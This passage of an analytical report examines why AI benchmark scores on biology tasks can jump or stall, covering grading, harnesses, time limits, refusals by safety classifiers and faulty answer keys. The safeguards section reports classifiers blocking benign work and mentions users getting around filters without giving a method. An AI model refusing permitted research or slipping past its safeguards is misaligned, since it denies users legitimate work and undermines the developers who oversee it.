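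The rule that solves this task would also solve the one on housekeeping genes, and LatchBio describes other groups of tasks that share an error. Two tasks, with data from different instruments, require the agent to correct for differences between samples before it sorts cells into clusters. In one of them, the largest share of a cluster from any single time point should be about 37.5%, but the two GPT models reported 97% to 99.5%. Their clusters separated the time points instead of the cell types. Several more tasks require knowing that a 10-micrometre bead on the measuring surface is not a cell, since one large egg cell can cover many beads.

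A rule that affects two of the 159 tasks can move the score by 1.3 points, and it would have to affect 16 to cause a 10-point jump. LatchBio gives examples of the shared errors without counting the tasks that each one blocks, so the mechanism is certain, but we don't know how large a jump it can cause. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point jump there could reflect a general advance in mathematics, or one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems.

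A score can also stall while a model is learning rules. If 16 tasks all require the same two rules, learning the first adds nothing to the score, and learning the second adds 10 points.

A total score may also stay flat because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others. In one SpatialBench task, models must calculate the correlation between two genes that help build myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The right answer is about 0.31. GPT-5.4 passed two of three attempts, but GPT-5.5 failed all three with an answer of −0.157, because it rescaled the data in a way that suits other instruments. The Claude models made a similar mistake by scaling every cell to the same total count. On a panel of only 374 genes, a few myelin genes make up much of that total, so when one of them rises, the rescaling lowers the others and can turn a positive correlation negative. GPT-5.5 presumably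 made up the lost passes on other tasks, since its overall score matched GPT-5.4's.

### All-or-nothing grading

A pass/fail score changes only when an answer crosses the passing threshold. In a SpatialBench task with a correct count of 850 immature egg cells, GPT-5.4 reported between 1,237 and 2,086, and GPT-5.5 reported between 1,510 and 3,463. The newer model was further off, but both scored zero. It would also have scored zero if it had come closer but still missed the tolerance. *scBench-Long* (2026), which covers long single-cell analyses, has an even stricter rule that fails the whole task for certain biologically incompatible answers, however good the rest of the work is.

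AI researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on two- and three-digit arithmetic stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

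In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the grading created the jump. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$, so a smooth rise in $p$ from 50% to 90% lifts the score from 3% to 59%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sharp rise became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models scored above chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

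Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match grading could make small improvements look like emergence. They considered this an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced pass/fail grading with the probability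 the model gave to the correct choice.

A second smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the choices, so it can improve even when the correct option's probability doesn't rise. If a model gives the correct option 25% and one wrong option 75%, its Brier score is 1.125. If it keeps the correct option at 25% but spreads the 75% evenly over three wrong options, the score improves to 0.75.

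*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump remains when the measure is changed. It criticises one of the emergence tests in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis as too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the threshold of 100.

All-or-nothing grading therefore explains many of the early jumps but not every flat stretch. Where Du and colleagues found a threshold, scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed it, so their result is better evidence for real stalls than for sudden jumps.

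### The missing units

The discussion so far holds only if ability can be measured in equal steps, and Lizka and Lewis both doubt that it can. Lizka describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks, where the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Such a score can roughly rank models and mark milestones, but it can't show that progress is slowing or that a new model is a major leap.

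Lewis takes the objection further, arguing that the units of ability follow from the choice of curve. A straight line with its ends cut off fits benchmark data almost as well as the logistic curve. On the straight line, equal steps in score are equal steps in ability, so a stall in score is a stall in ability. Calling a jump an artefact therefore assumes that some other scale is the right one.

Lizka has more confidence in measures with real-world units, such as the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Lewis isn't convinced by these either. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, so if ability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more ability than all earlier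 progress in AI.

The objection is sound, but a forecaster doesn't need a universal unit of ability. A forecast about faster research could use analyst hours saved or the share of analyses that need no correction. Improving reliability from 95% to 99% may matter more in those units than improving it from 40% to 60%, if it lets a laboratory stop checking every result.

### When the jump is real

New training methods can produce large gains between one release and the next. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of Sinha and colleagues' running-total task in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Step counts exaggerate gains at the top of the scale, but the improvement remains after converting them to error rates. Under the simple formula,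 going from 4 steps to 100 means that the error rate per step fell more than twentyfold. The comparison mixes the effect of new training with the effect of reasoning before answering, since V3 had to answer immediately. Reasoning models were also unaffected by their own earlier mistakes, which suggests a change in how they work as well as in how often they err.

Lewis notes that Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks also began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but suspects that part of the acceleration came from new tests suited to those models.

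Training aimed at one domain can have a similar effect there. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that extra training on a task lets weaker models perform above chance, and that more training data extends this to even weaker models. A developer that trained on spatial biology could therefore cause a jump on SpatialBench earlier than general progress would. The model would be better at analysing spatial data, but that would be little reason to expect better virology troubleshooting.

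### Evidence that would tell them apart

Partial-credit scores are the most obvious check. If they rise steadily while the pass rate stalls, models were improving in ways that pass/fail grading didn't measure. If partial-credit scores and the pass rate both stay flat and then rise together, a real jump is more likely.

Some kinds of partial credit are more reliable than others, however. Diks and colleagues had language models judge 792 SpatialBench-Long runs against a checklist of key decisions. The 47 runs that passed earned 72.2% of the checklist credit on average, and the failed runs earned 45.8%. The judges agreed closely with each other, but their scores also reflected the style of the model that did the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 tied for the most passes, but Gemini averaged 46.5% on the checklist and GPT-5.5 about 63%. On the 16 image-analysis tasks in BIABench, Pan and colleagues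 couldn't tell a correct run from a wrong one by its process score. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) records the number of completed steps separately from the final result, but its grading instructions put evidence of completion ahead of numerical accuracy. A score computed from the answer itself, such as its distance from the correct count, is less open to these problems.

The success rate at each step would show whether a jump on long tasks comes from compounding. This rate is hard to measure because an average over different tasks can mislead. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in half the tasks and 80% of the time in the other half. The average is 89.5%, which would predict a pass rate of 33% over ten steps. The actual pass rate is 51%, because most of the successes come from the easier half.

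Steps can also become harder when they belong to a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments that gave two open models the same problem at two lengths. Each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Zhao estimates that the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. Testers therefore can't predict success on a ten-step task by raising the per-step reliability from short tasks to the tenth power. They need to check the work at a fixed point inside the long task, and pass rates for finished tasks can't replace that check.

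Reporting repeated attempts task by task helps identify a missing rule. On SpatialBench-Long, Opus 4.6 and a Kimi model each passed four of 72 attempts in the same harness, but Opus passed once on each of four tasks, while Kimi passed twice on each of two. If a new model gains 10 points because many unrelated tasks go from one pass in three to two in three, it has become more reliable. If the gain comes from a few related tasks that go from no passes to three in three, it has probably learned a rule. New tasks can then show how far the rule extends, for instance whether a model that now counts donors in tissue data also counts animals rather than cells in a drug experiment.

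## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

Changing the harness, the software around the model, can raise a benchmark score as much as a new generation of models does, or not at all. The effect depends on the model, the tasks and the harness being replaced. A score can therefore jump when only the software has improved, or stall because the software keeps a better model from scoring higher.

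### Three harnesses for Opus 4.5

Workman and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 on the original 146 SpatialBench tasks in three harnesses. It scored 38.4% in the minimal harness, 48.1% in Claude Code (Anthropic's harness for programming) and 61.7% in the agent that LatchBio sells to biologists. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest scores are almost 10 points apart, so chance can't explain the whole 23-point gap.

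Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, gained more than Opus 4.5 from the switch to Claude Code. Its score rose from 28.3% to 45.1%, above Opus 4.5's score in the minimal harness. Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 10 points in the minimal harness and by only 3 in Claude Code.

The effect on Opus 4.5 varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Minimal | Claude Code | LatchBio's agent | Gain, minimal to LatchBio |
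|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control (removing bad cells) | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% | 34.1 |
| Clustering (grouping similar cells) | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 32.6 |
| Differential expression (finding genes that differ between groups) | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% | 26.9 |
| Dimensionality reduction (summarising many genes in a few axes) | 51.1% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 24.5 |
| Cell typing | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% | 21.8 |
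| Normalisation (making measurements comparable) | 61.9% | 52.4% | 73.8% | 11.9 |
| Spatial analysis | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 4.5 |

Workman and colleagues think the better harnesses mainly help with tasks that need many steps and intermediate programming. Clustering fits that explanation. In the minimal harness, Opus 4.5 finished more than a third of its runs in a single step. It passed 26% of those, compared with 50% of runs with six or more steps, though the longer runs may have been on different tasks. A harness that prompts the model to plan and check its work would presumably produce fewer one-step answers.

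Quality control gained the most, but it fits less well. Its tasks depend heavily on choosing a cutoff that suits the instrument, and most of the gain came from switching from Claude Code to LatchBio's agent. A harness can supply this specialist knowledge in its prompt, and Workman and colleagues list "calibration routines" as something a harness could provide. Their paper doesn't describe the agent in enough detail to show whether it did so.

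LatchBio wrote the tasks, ran the test and sells the harness that scored highest. The company also promotes SpatialBench as a tool for test-driven development, in which engineers adjust an agent until it passes. If LatchBio's engineers used these 146 tasks that way, some of their agent's 61.7% score reflects familiarity with the test. Nobody has published a score for the agent on tasks its engineers had never seen. The 10-point gain from the minimal harness to Claude Code is smaller but more convincing, because LatchBio had no commercial reason to favour Claude Code.

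### The same two models, a fall or a leap

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, the academic team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard harness. A week later, the team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had run the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. Correcting grading errors then raised that score to 95%.

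The effect of the harness was very different for Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released three months earlier:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The new model scored 9 points lower than the old one in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. A chart of only the CORE-Agent scores would have shown a stall when the Claude Code scores made one of the largest jumps on any scientific benchmark.

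The table also shows why the harness's share of a score often has no single value. From Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the score rises by 27 points. Changing the model first and the harness second credits the model with −9 points and the harness with +36. Changing the harness first gives exactly the opposite split. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other:

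$$\text{interaction}=(78-42)-(42-51)=45\text{ points}$$

If the harness added the same number of points to every model's score, the interaction would be zero and the split would be the same in either order.

The scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 45 tasks. On that basis, Opus 4.1 solved only four fewer tasks in Claude Code, which could easily be luck, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 gained about 14 and 18 points. A bigger budget doesn't explain the results either. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, running the full set of tasks with Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and at least $153 in CORE-Agent.

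The HAL team wasn't sure what caused the difference. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Either explanation would make trends measured with a single harness less reliable. The team had built its leaderboard on the assumption that one harness would serve all models about equally well, and it said this assumption might no longer hold.

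Software engineering is an example of the opposite pattern, where stronger models need the harness less. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares an elaborate harness, SWE-agent, with a minimal one on a set of programming tasks. SWE-agent added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The new model was thus 12 points better than the old one in the minimal harness but less than 7 points better in SWE-agent. The pattern was fairly smooth for the Qwen family of models but not for DeepSeek's, possibly because the weakest models couldn't use a complex harness.

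### Large and small effects in 2026

The 2026 studies disagree about the size of the effect, largely because they compare different harnesses. LatchBio usually compares two general-purpose coding harnesses and finds small differences. Muralidharan and colleagues tested five models on their epigenomics tasks, both in Pi, an open-source harness with a very short prompt, and in the model developer's own harness (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex). Scores in Pi ranged from 0.3 points lower for Opus 4.7 to 5.1 points higher for GPT-5.5, and the confidence intervals overlapped for every model.

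LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 attempts at the 21 tasks in scBench-Long when run in Claude Code, and 13 when run in Pi. GPT-5.4 passed six in Pi and two in Codex. GPT-5.5 passed ten in each, but on different tasks. Differences of three or four passes could easily be noise.

Other groups found larger effects. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, with a language model as the grader. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. Their ranking therefore depended on the harness, with GLM 25 points ahead in Claude Code and 5 points behind in Codex.

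Pan and colleagues varied the harness and the model separately in BIABench, their image-analysis benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 0.50 to 0.65 out of 1 across six harnesses, and six models in one harness scored from 0.51 to 0.65. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.07 in one harness and lost by 0.02 in another. *BiomniBench*, a May 2026 set of 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks, likewise found that the harness shifted scores by more than the gap between successive model generations. BiomniBench grades how an agent worked as well as what it concluded, so a harness that makes the model document its steps may gain points there that it wouldn't gain on SpatialBench.

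The table shows the largest gap for a single model in each study that reports one:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, 42% | Claude Code, 78% |
| SpatialBench | Opus 4.5 | Minimal, 38.4% | LatchBio's agent, 61.7% |
| SciWorkBench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Code, 22.1 | Codex, 37.6 |
| BIABench | GPT-5.6 Sol | CopilotJ, 0.50 | Claude Code, 0.65 |
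| scBench-Long | GPT-5.4 | Codex, 3.2% | Pi, 9.5% |
| EpiBench | GPT-5.5 | Codex, 39.9% | Pi, 45.0% |

Specialised biology harnesses tend to score higher than general ones when their makers run the test. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports 52.2% for the company's own Biomni Lab on a bioinformatics benchmark, compared with 39.5% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Phylo doesn't name the model inside Biomni Lab, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect. In Pan and colleagues' test, where all six harnesses ran the same model, the three built for biology scored lower (0.50 to 0.57) than the three general coding harnesses (0.58 to 0.65). Some of the biology harnesses were designed to work alongside a human, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

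### What a few lines of prompt can do

In July 2026, LatchBio tried to find out which part of the harness matters. Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 points higher in Pi than in Claude Code on short pharmacology tasks, but 4.8 points lower on scBench-Long. *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* describes an experiment that kept Pi's tools and added instructions modelled on Claude Code's. Pi's results came closest to Claude Code's pattern when the model was told to keep a to-do list and verify its result before finishing. Another instruction, to claim only what the data robustly support, lowered the scores.

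One pharmacology task shows how checking can lead a model to the wrong answer. The agent sees images of three drug candidates and must decide which, if any, should advance. The correct answer is none, because no candidate both kills the tumour and spares healthy tissue. In Pi, the model reached that answer in about ten steps. In Claude Code, it wrote many scripts to measure the images, took nearly 30 steps, and wrongly concluded in all three attempts that a candidate should advance.

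LatchBio concluded that the difference comes from the prompts, not the tools. That is plausible, but the gap on scBench-Long is only three attempts out of 63. The company also found that its four prompt variants together solved 14 percentage points more of those tasks than the best single variant. But the four variants together had twelve attempts at each task, while the single variant had three, so the combined result would probably be higher even if all four prompts were identical.

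LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compared 508 paired runs of Opus 5 in Claude Code and Pi. The two harnesses agreed on 87% of the pairs and each passed about half of the rest, although Pi cost a quarter as much. Much of the 13% disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs rather than evidence that the harnesses solve different problems. On EpiBench, GPT-5.5 in Pi passed some but not all of its three attempts on 22 of 106 tasks, which means that two attempts at the same task would disagree about 14% of the time. In BIABench, variation between runs accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of harness did.

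### Why METR found no difference

METR's results are the main evidence against a large harness effect. METR measured most of its time horizons with two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and executes the best one. Critics suspected that these harnesses understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

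In February 2026, METR reported a comparison of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It used bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times, to see how often one piece of software beat the other. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

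In three of these comparisons, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 36 points above the same model in CORE-Agent, 10 points above it in SpatialBench's minimal harness, and level with it in ReAct. Claude Code's advantage clearly depends on the harness it is compared with. ReAct puts few constraints on the model and gave it 8 million tokens per task, while CORE-Agent's instructions may have hindered it. But ReAct and SpatialBench's minimal harness are both simple loops, so simplicity alone doesn't make a harness weak.

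The tasks also differ. METR's are mostly software tasks, which developers train their models on heavily, so a prompt about how to work may add little. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small effects on programming tasks. The same model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, though tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. In biology, a harness may supply knowledge that the model lacks or fails to use.

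METR adds that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but its tests have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two harnesses were "rough around the edges" and that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might have done better.

Finally, a time horizon is less sensitive to modest gains than a pass rate. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent that passes 60% of tasks of a given length instead of 50% has a time horizon only 36% longer. By comparison, the horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. METR's result is therefore good evidence that a new harness won't double a model's time horizon on software tasks, but weak evidence about whether one could add 10 points to a biology score.

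### Running out of time

Every harness limits the agent's time, steps or tokens, and graders usually count an unfinished task as a failure. Most models used far fewer than the 100 steps SpatialBench allows, but the two Grok models reached the limit in 119 attempts and failed all of them. They averaged about seven formatting errors per attempt, and each error used up a step. Workman and colleagues attribute this to the models, but a harness with looser formatting rules might still have raised the Grok models' scores.

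A time limit that older models rarely reach can become a problem for newer ones that work longer. On scBench-Long, 9% of Opus 5's runs lasted more than three hours, compared with 1% of Opus 4.8's. In each of the three runs that hit the six-hour limit, the agent was waiting for a background job that never reported back. This is partly a weakness in the model, since a competent analyst would check whether the job had crashed. When LatchBio removed unanswered runs from another long benchmark, SpatialBench-Long, Opus 5's pass rate rose modestly, from 25.0% to 27.8%, still 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. LatchBio kept the limits because its human experts had the same ones.

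Time limits can lower slow models' scores more. In BIABench, they stopped about a fifth of the runs with the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, but almost none with GPT-5.6 Sol. Pan and colleagues also found a software fault: Claude Code treated empty replies from the server as finished turns when it ran two of the open models. They left out those pairings, whose very low scores could have been wrongly attributed to the models.

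METR used an easily copied method to check whether the token limit was lowering agents' scores. It recalculated each agent's score at smaller token budgets, counting every run that hadn't finished within the budget as a failure. If the score levels off well before the real limit, more tokens probably won't help. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

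### When safeguards answer instead of the model

Safeguards can produce a false stall more directly, by sending requests to an older model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it. This happened in fewer than 5% of all sessions, but Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the fallback model was Opus 5.

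If the classifiers flag every task in a biology benchmark, a test of Fable 5 with the fallback measures the older model, Opus 4.8, and the chart will show a stall however capable Fable 5 is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how easily testers could miss this. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, and had to choose between scoring it as a failure and sending the question to Opus 4.8.

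Whether refusals count as failures can decide which model looks better. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered on MedQA, a medical exam, but only 79.7% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8, which refused almost no questions, scored 95.0%. Fable 5, the newer model, therefore looks either 1.6 points better or 15.3 points worse. The 96.6% could be too high if the classifiers let through the easier questions, so a fair comparison would score Opus 4.8 on the same subset. On another test in the study, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 items, too many for the result to measure its ability.

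Testers also can't always remove the affected tasks in advance. LatchBio's *When It Answers, Fable 5.1 Is Strong* found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis, and in the median case it had already run four commands. The safeguards blocked benign tasks as well as dangerous ones. In two of BIABench's six harnesses, filters stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing images related to the virus that causes COVID-19. Pan and colleagues excluded those runs from the averages, whereas Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard counts refusals as failures. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, reports that filters blocked 585 of Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and warns that scoring refusals as failures partly measures how well a model gets past filters.

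Developers avoid the problem by testing versions without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Testing Fable 5 with its biology safeguards on would have measured mostly the classifiers. Models of this class did better than specialised protein models, though they weren't explicitly trained for the task, and Anthropic cites this result as a reason for the broad biology safeguards on Fable 5.

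Some users also find ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. A developer therefore has to know both what the model could do if the safeguards failed and how likely they are to fail. A forecaster estimating how much Fable 5 will speed up ordinary biology research instead needs the score with the safeguards on, because that is the version most scientists can use.

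### One harness for the trend, another for the ceiling

To measure a trend, testers should keep the harness fixed and rerun older models whenever they have to change it. A fixed harness can still distort the trend, as CORE-Agent did when it made Opus 4.5 look worse than Opus 4.1, so it is safer to run two quite different harnesses side by side. On EpiBench, the score rose by 9.7 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and by 8.5 points in Pi. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Pi run of Opus 4.8 used the model's maximum effort setting, but the similar gains make it unlikely that either harness created the rise.

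To judge what a capable user could reach, testers need the best available harness and serious elicitation, meaning effort spent getting the model to perform its best. They might try several prompts, add specialist tools, raise the limits or allow repeated attempts. Picking the highest score can then overstate what the model can do. If six harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3 points, the highest of the six scores will be almost 4 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

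Repeated attempts also help only a user who can recognise the right answer. In BIABench, taking the best of three attempts brought five of the six harnesses within 0.04 of each other, but Pan and colleagues could identify the best attempt only with an answer key, which a biologist analysing new data doesn't have.

Even so, a forecaster who looks only at fixed-harness scores can be late to notice an improvement. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on SpatialBench with the minimal harness and 61.7% with LatchBio's agent. None of the newer models that LatchBio and Anthropic tested on the unfiltered tasks the following May reached 61.7%. The task sets differed slightly, and LatchBio may have tuned its agent to the test. But if its score is even roughly right, a well-equipped laboratory had that level of performance at least five months before ordinary benchmark scores showed it.

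## What happens to the trend when a benchmark is cleaned up?

Cleaning up a benchmark can raise its scores by 8 to 37 points without any change in the models. It can also lower them if the makers add harder tasks while fixing faulty ones. So a chart that joins old and new scores can show a jump or stall caused by changes to the benchmark rather than to the models.

### The arithmetic of a wrong answer key

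Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys, so that an agent with the right answer always fails them. If $f$ is the share of faulty tasks and $p$ is the model's pass rate on the sound ones, then

$$\text{score}=(1-f)\,p$$

If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and mark every answer wrong, a perfect model scores only 80%, and a model that gets 95% of the other tasks right scores 76%. Progress then appears to stall below 80%, and a forecaster may conclude that the last fifth of the tasks is too hard for AI. Removing the faulty tasks raises the second model's score from 76% to 95%, though the model itself hasn't changed. Something similar happened on CORE-Bench, where correcting grading errors raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

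Faulty tasks shrink the gaps between models' scores, so a cleanup raises strong models' scores most. It adds 19 points for a model that is right 95% of the time and 6 for one that is right 30% of the time.

### BixBench, from about 21% to 98%

BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2025, gives an agent real biological datasets and asks 205 short questions about them. The best agents at the time answered about 17% to 21% of the open-ended questions correctly, according to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026. The same preprint reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on a cleaned-up set of 50 questions.

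Phylo, which sells the Biomni Lab agent, made that set in February 2026. The best agent it tested on the full benchmark got only about half the questions right, but its users found such agents helpful, so the company looked into the wrong answers. Some were real mistakes, such as confusing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. Others came from vague questions, including one that didn't specify whether "benign" included "likely benign". In some cases the answer key was wrong, for example because the reference analysis had run DESeq2, a program that expects raw counts, on data that had already been normalised.

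Phylo took a sample of the questions, dropped some and reviewed the rest with domain experts. The dataset's description, *BixBench-Verified-50*, states that 17 of the 50 final questions differ from the originals. Some have a corrected answer or clearer wording, and others now name the tool or method behind the reference answer. Naming it removes an ambiguity but also a decision the agent previously had to make.

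Phylo then ran the same four agents on both sets:

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

The stronger agents gained more, as the formula predicts. Taken literally, the formula implies that between 37% and 46% of the original questions were faulty. That share is high but possible, since Phylo revised 34% of the questions it kept and dropped others.

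These reruns let us split the rise from 21% to 98% into parts. If we use Biomni Lab to link the old and new questions, 31 points came from better agents on the old questions, 36.5 from the change of questions, and 9 from better agents on the new ones. If we use GPT-5.2 instead, the change of questions accounts for 23 points. The change of questions therefore explains between 30% and 47% of the rise. The remaining improvement is still very large, though it includes better harnesses as well as better models.

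### Who reports the high scores, and the last wrong answer

Most of the scores near 90% come from companies that sell the agent they tested. Biomni Lab's 88.7% is from Phylo, which also chose the questions. K-Dense reports 90% for its own agent, and Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92% for the company's agent Axon. The test conditions differ as well:

| System | Tester | Conditions | Score |
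|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | Phylo | Short answers | 88.7% |
| K-Dense Web | K-Dense | Short answers | 90% |
| Axon, running Opus 4.6 | Mirror Physics | Multiple choice, majority vote over five attempts | 92% |
| Opus 4.7 with scientific skills | April preprint | No web access | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 with scientific skills | April preprint | No web access | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 with two sets of skills | April preprint | Web access | 98% |

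GPT-5.5 had more "skills" (packages of instructions and resources that an agent can consult) than GPT-5.4, and it could also use the web. The preprint attributes most of the errors in the offline runs to missing resources, such as databases of biological pathways, so differences between the models themselves may explain little of the ten-point gap. The gap is also only five questions. If two equally good systems differ on five questions, one of them gets all five right about one time in sixteen.

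GPT-5.5 had only one answer marked wrong, and that marking is debatable. The question involves correlations with "essentiality", or how badly cells need a gene. The data file records what happens to cells when researchers disable each gene, with more negative numbers for genes the cells need more. GPT-5.5 used the numbers as they stood and chose the gene CCND1. The answer key has CDKN1A, which ranks first only if the sign is reversed so that a higher number means a more essential gene.

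K-Dense Web and Axon made the same choice. Mirror Physics blames the question's wording, and found that Axon answered correctly once it was clearer. But the answer key uses the ordinary meaning of "essential", and a biologist who knew the dataset would probably think to check the sign. Phylo says it deliberately kept questions in which a competent expert could fill in the missing details. Whether GPT-5.5 made an error depends on how much an agent should have to work out for itself.

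The companies' accounts of their own errors also need checking. K-Dense describes one of its five misses as basically a formatting or precision problem, because the agent answered 5.831 and the key is 5.81. Rounding 5.831 to two decimals gives 5.83, so the answer was close but wrong.

Mirror Physics considers the set saturated, and Edison Scientific has since built BixBench3, which has 20 much larger tasks.

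### The same questions before and after correction

Phylo changed some questions and dropped others at the same time, so its results don't show how much each step contributed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, is a cleaner test.

FutureHouse audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. The way the exam was built encouraged such errors. Question writers had to submit questions that leading models failed, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key can pass this filter because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys,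 and models fail all of these but solve 80% of the others. The filter then keeps 5 faulty questions for every 19 sound ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

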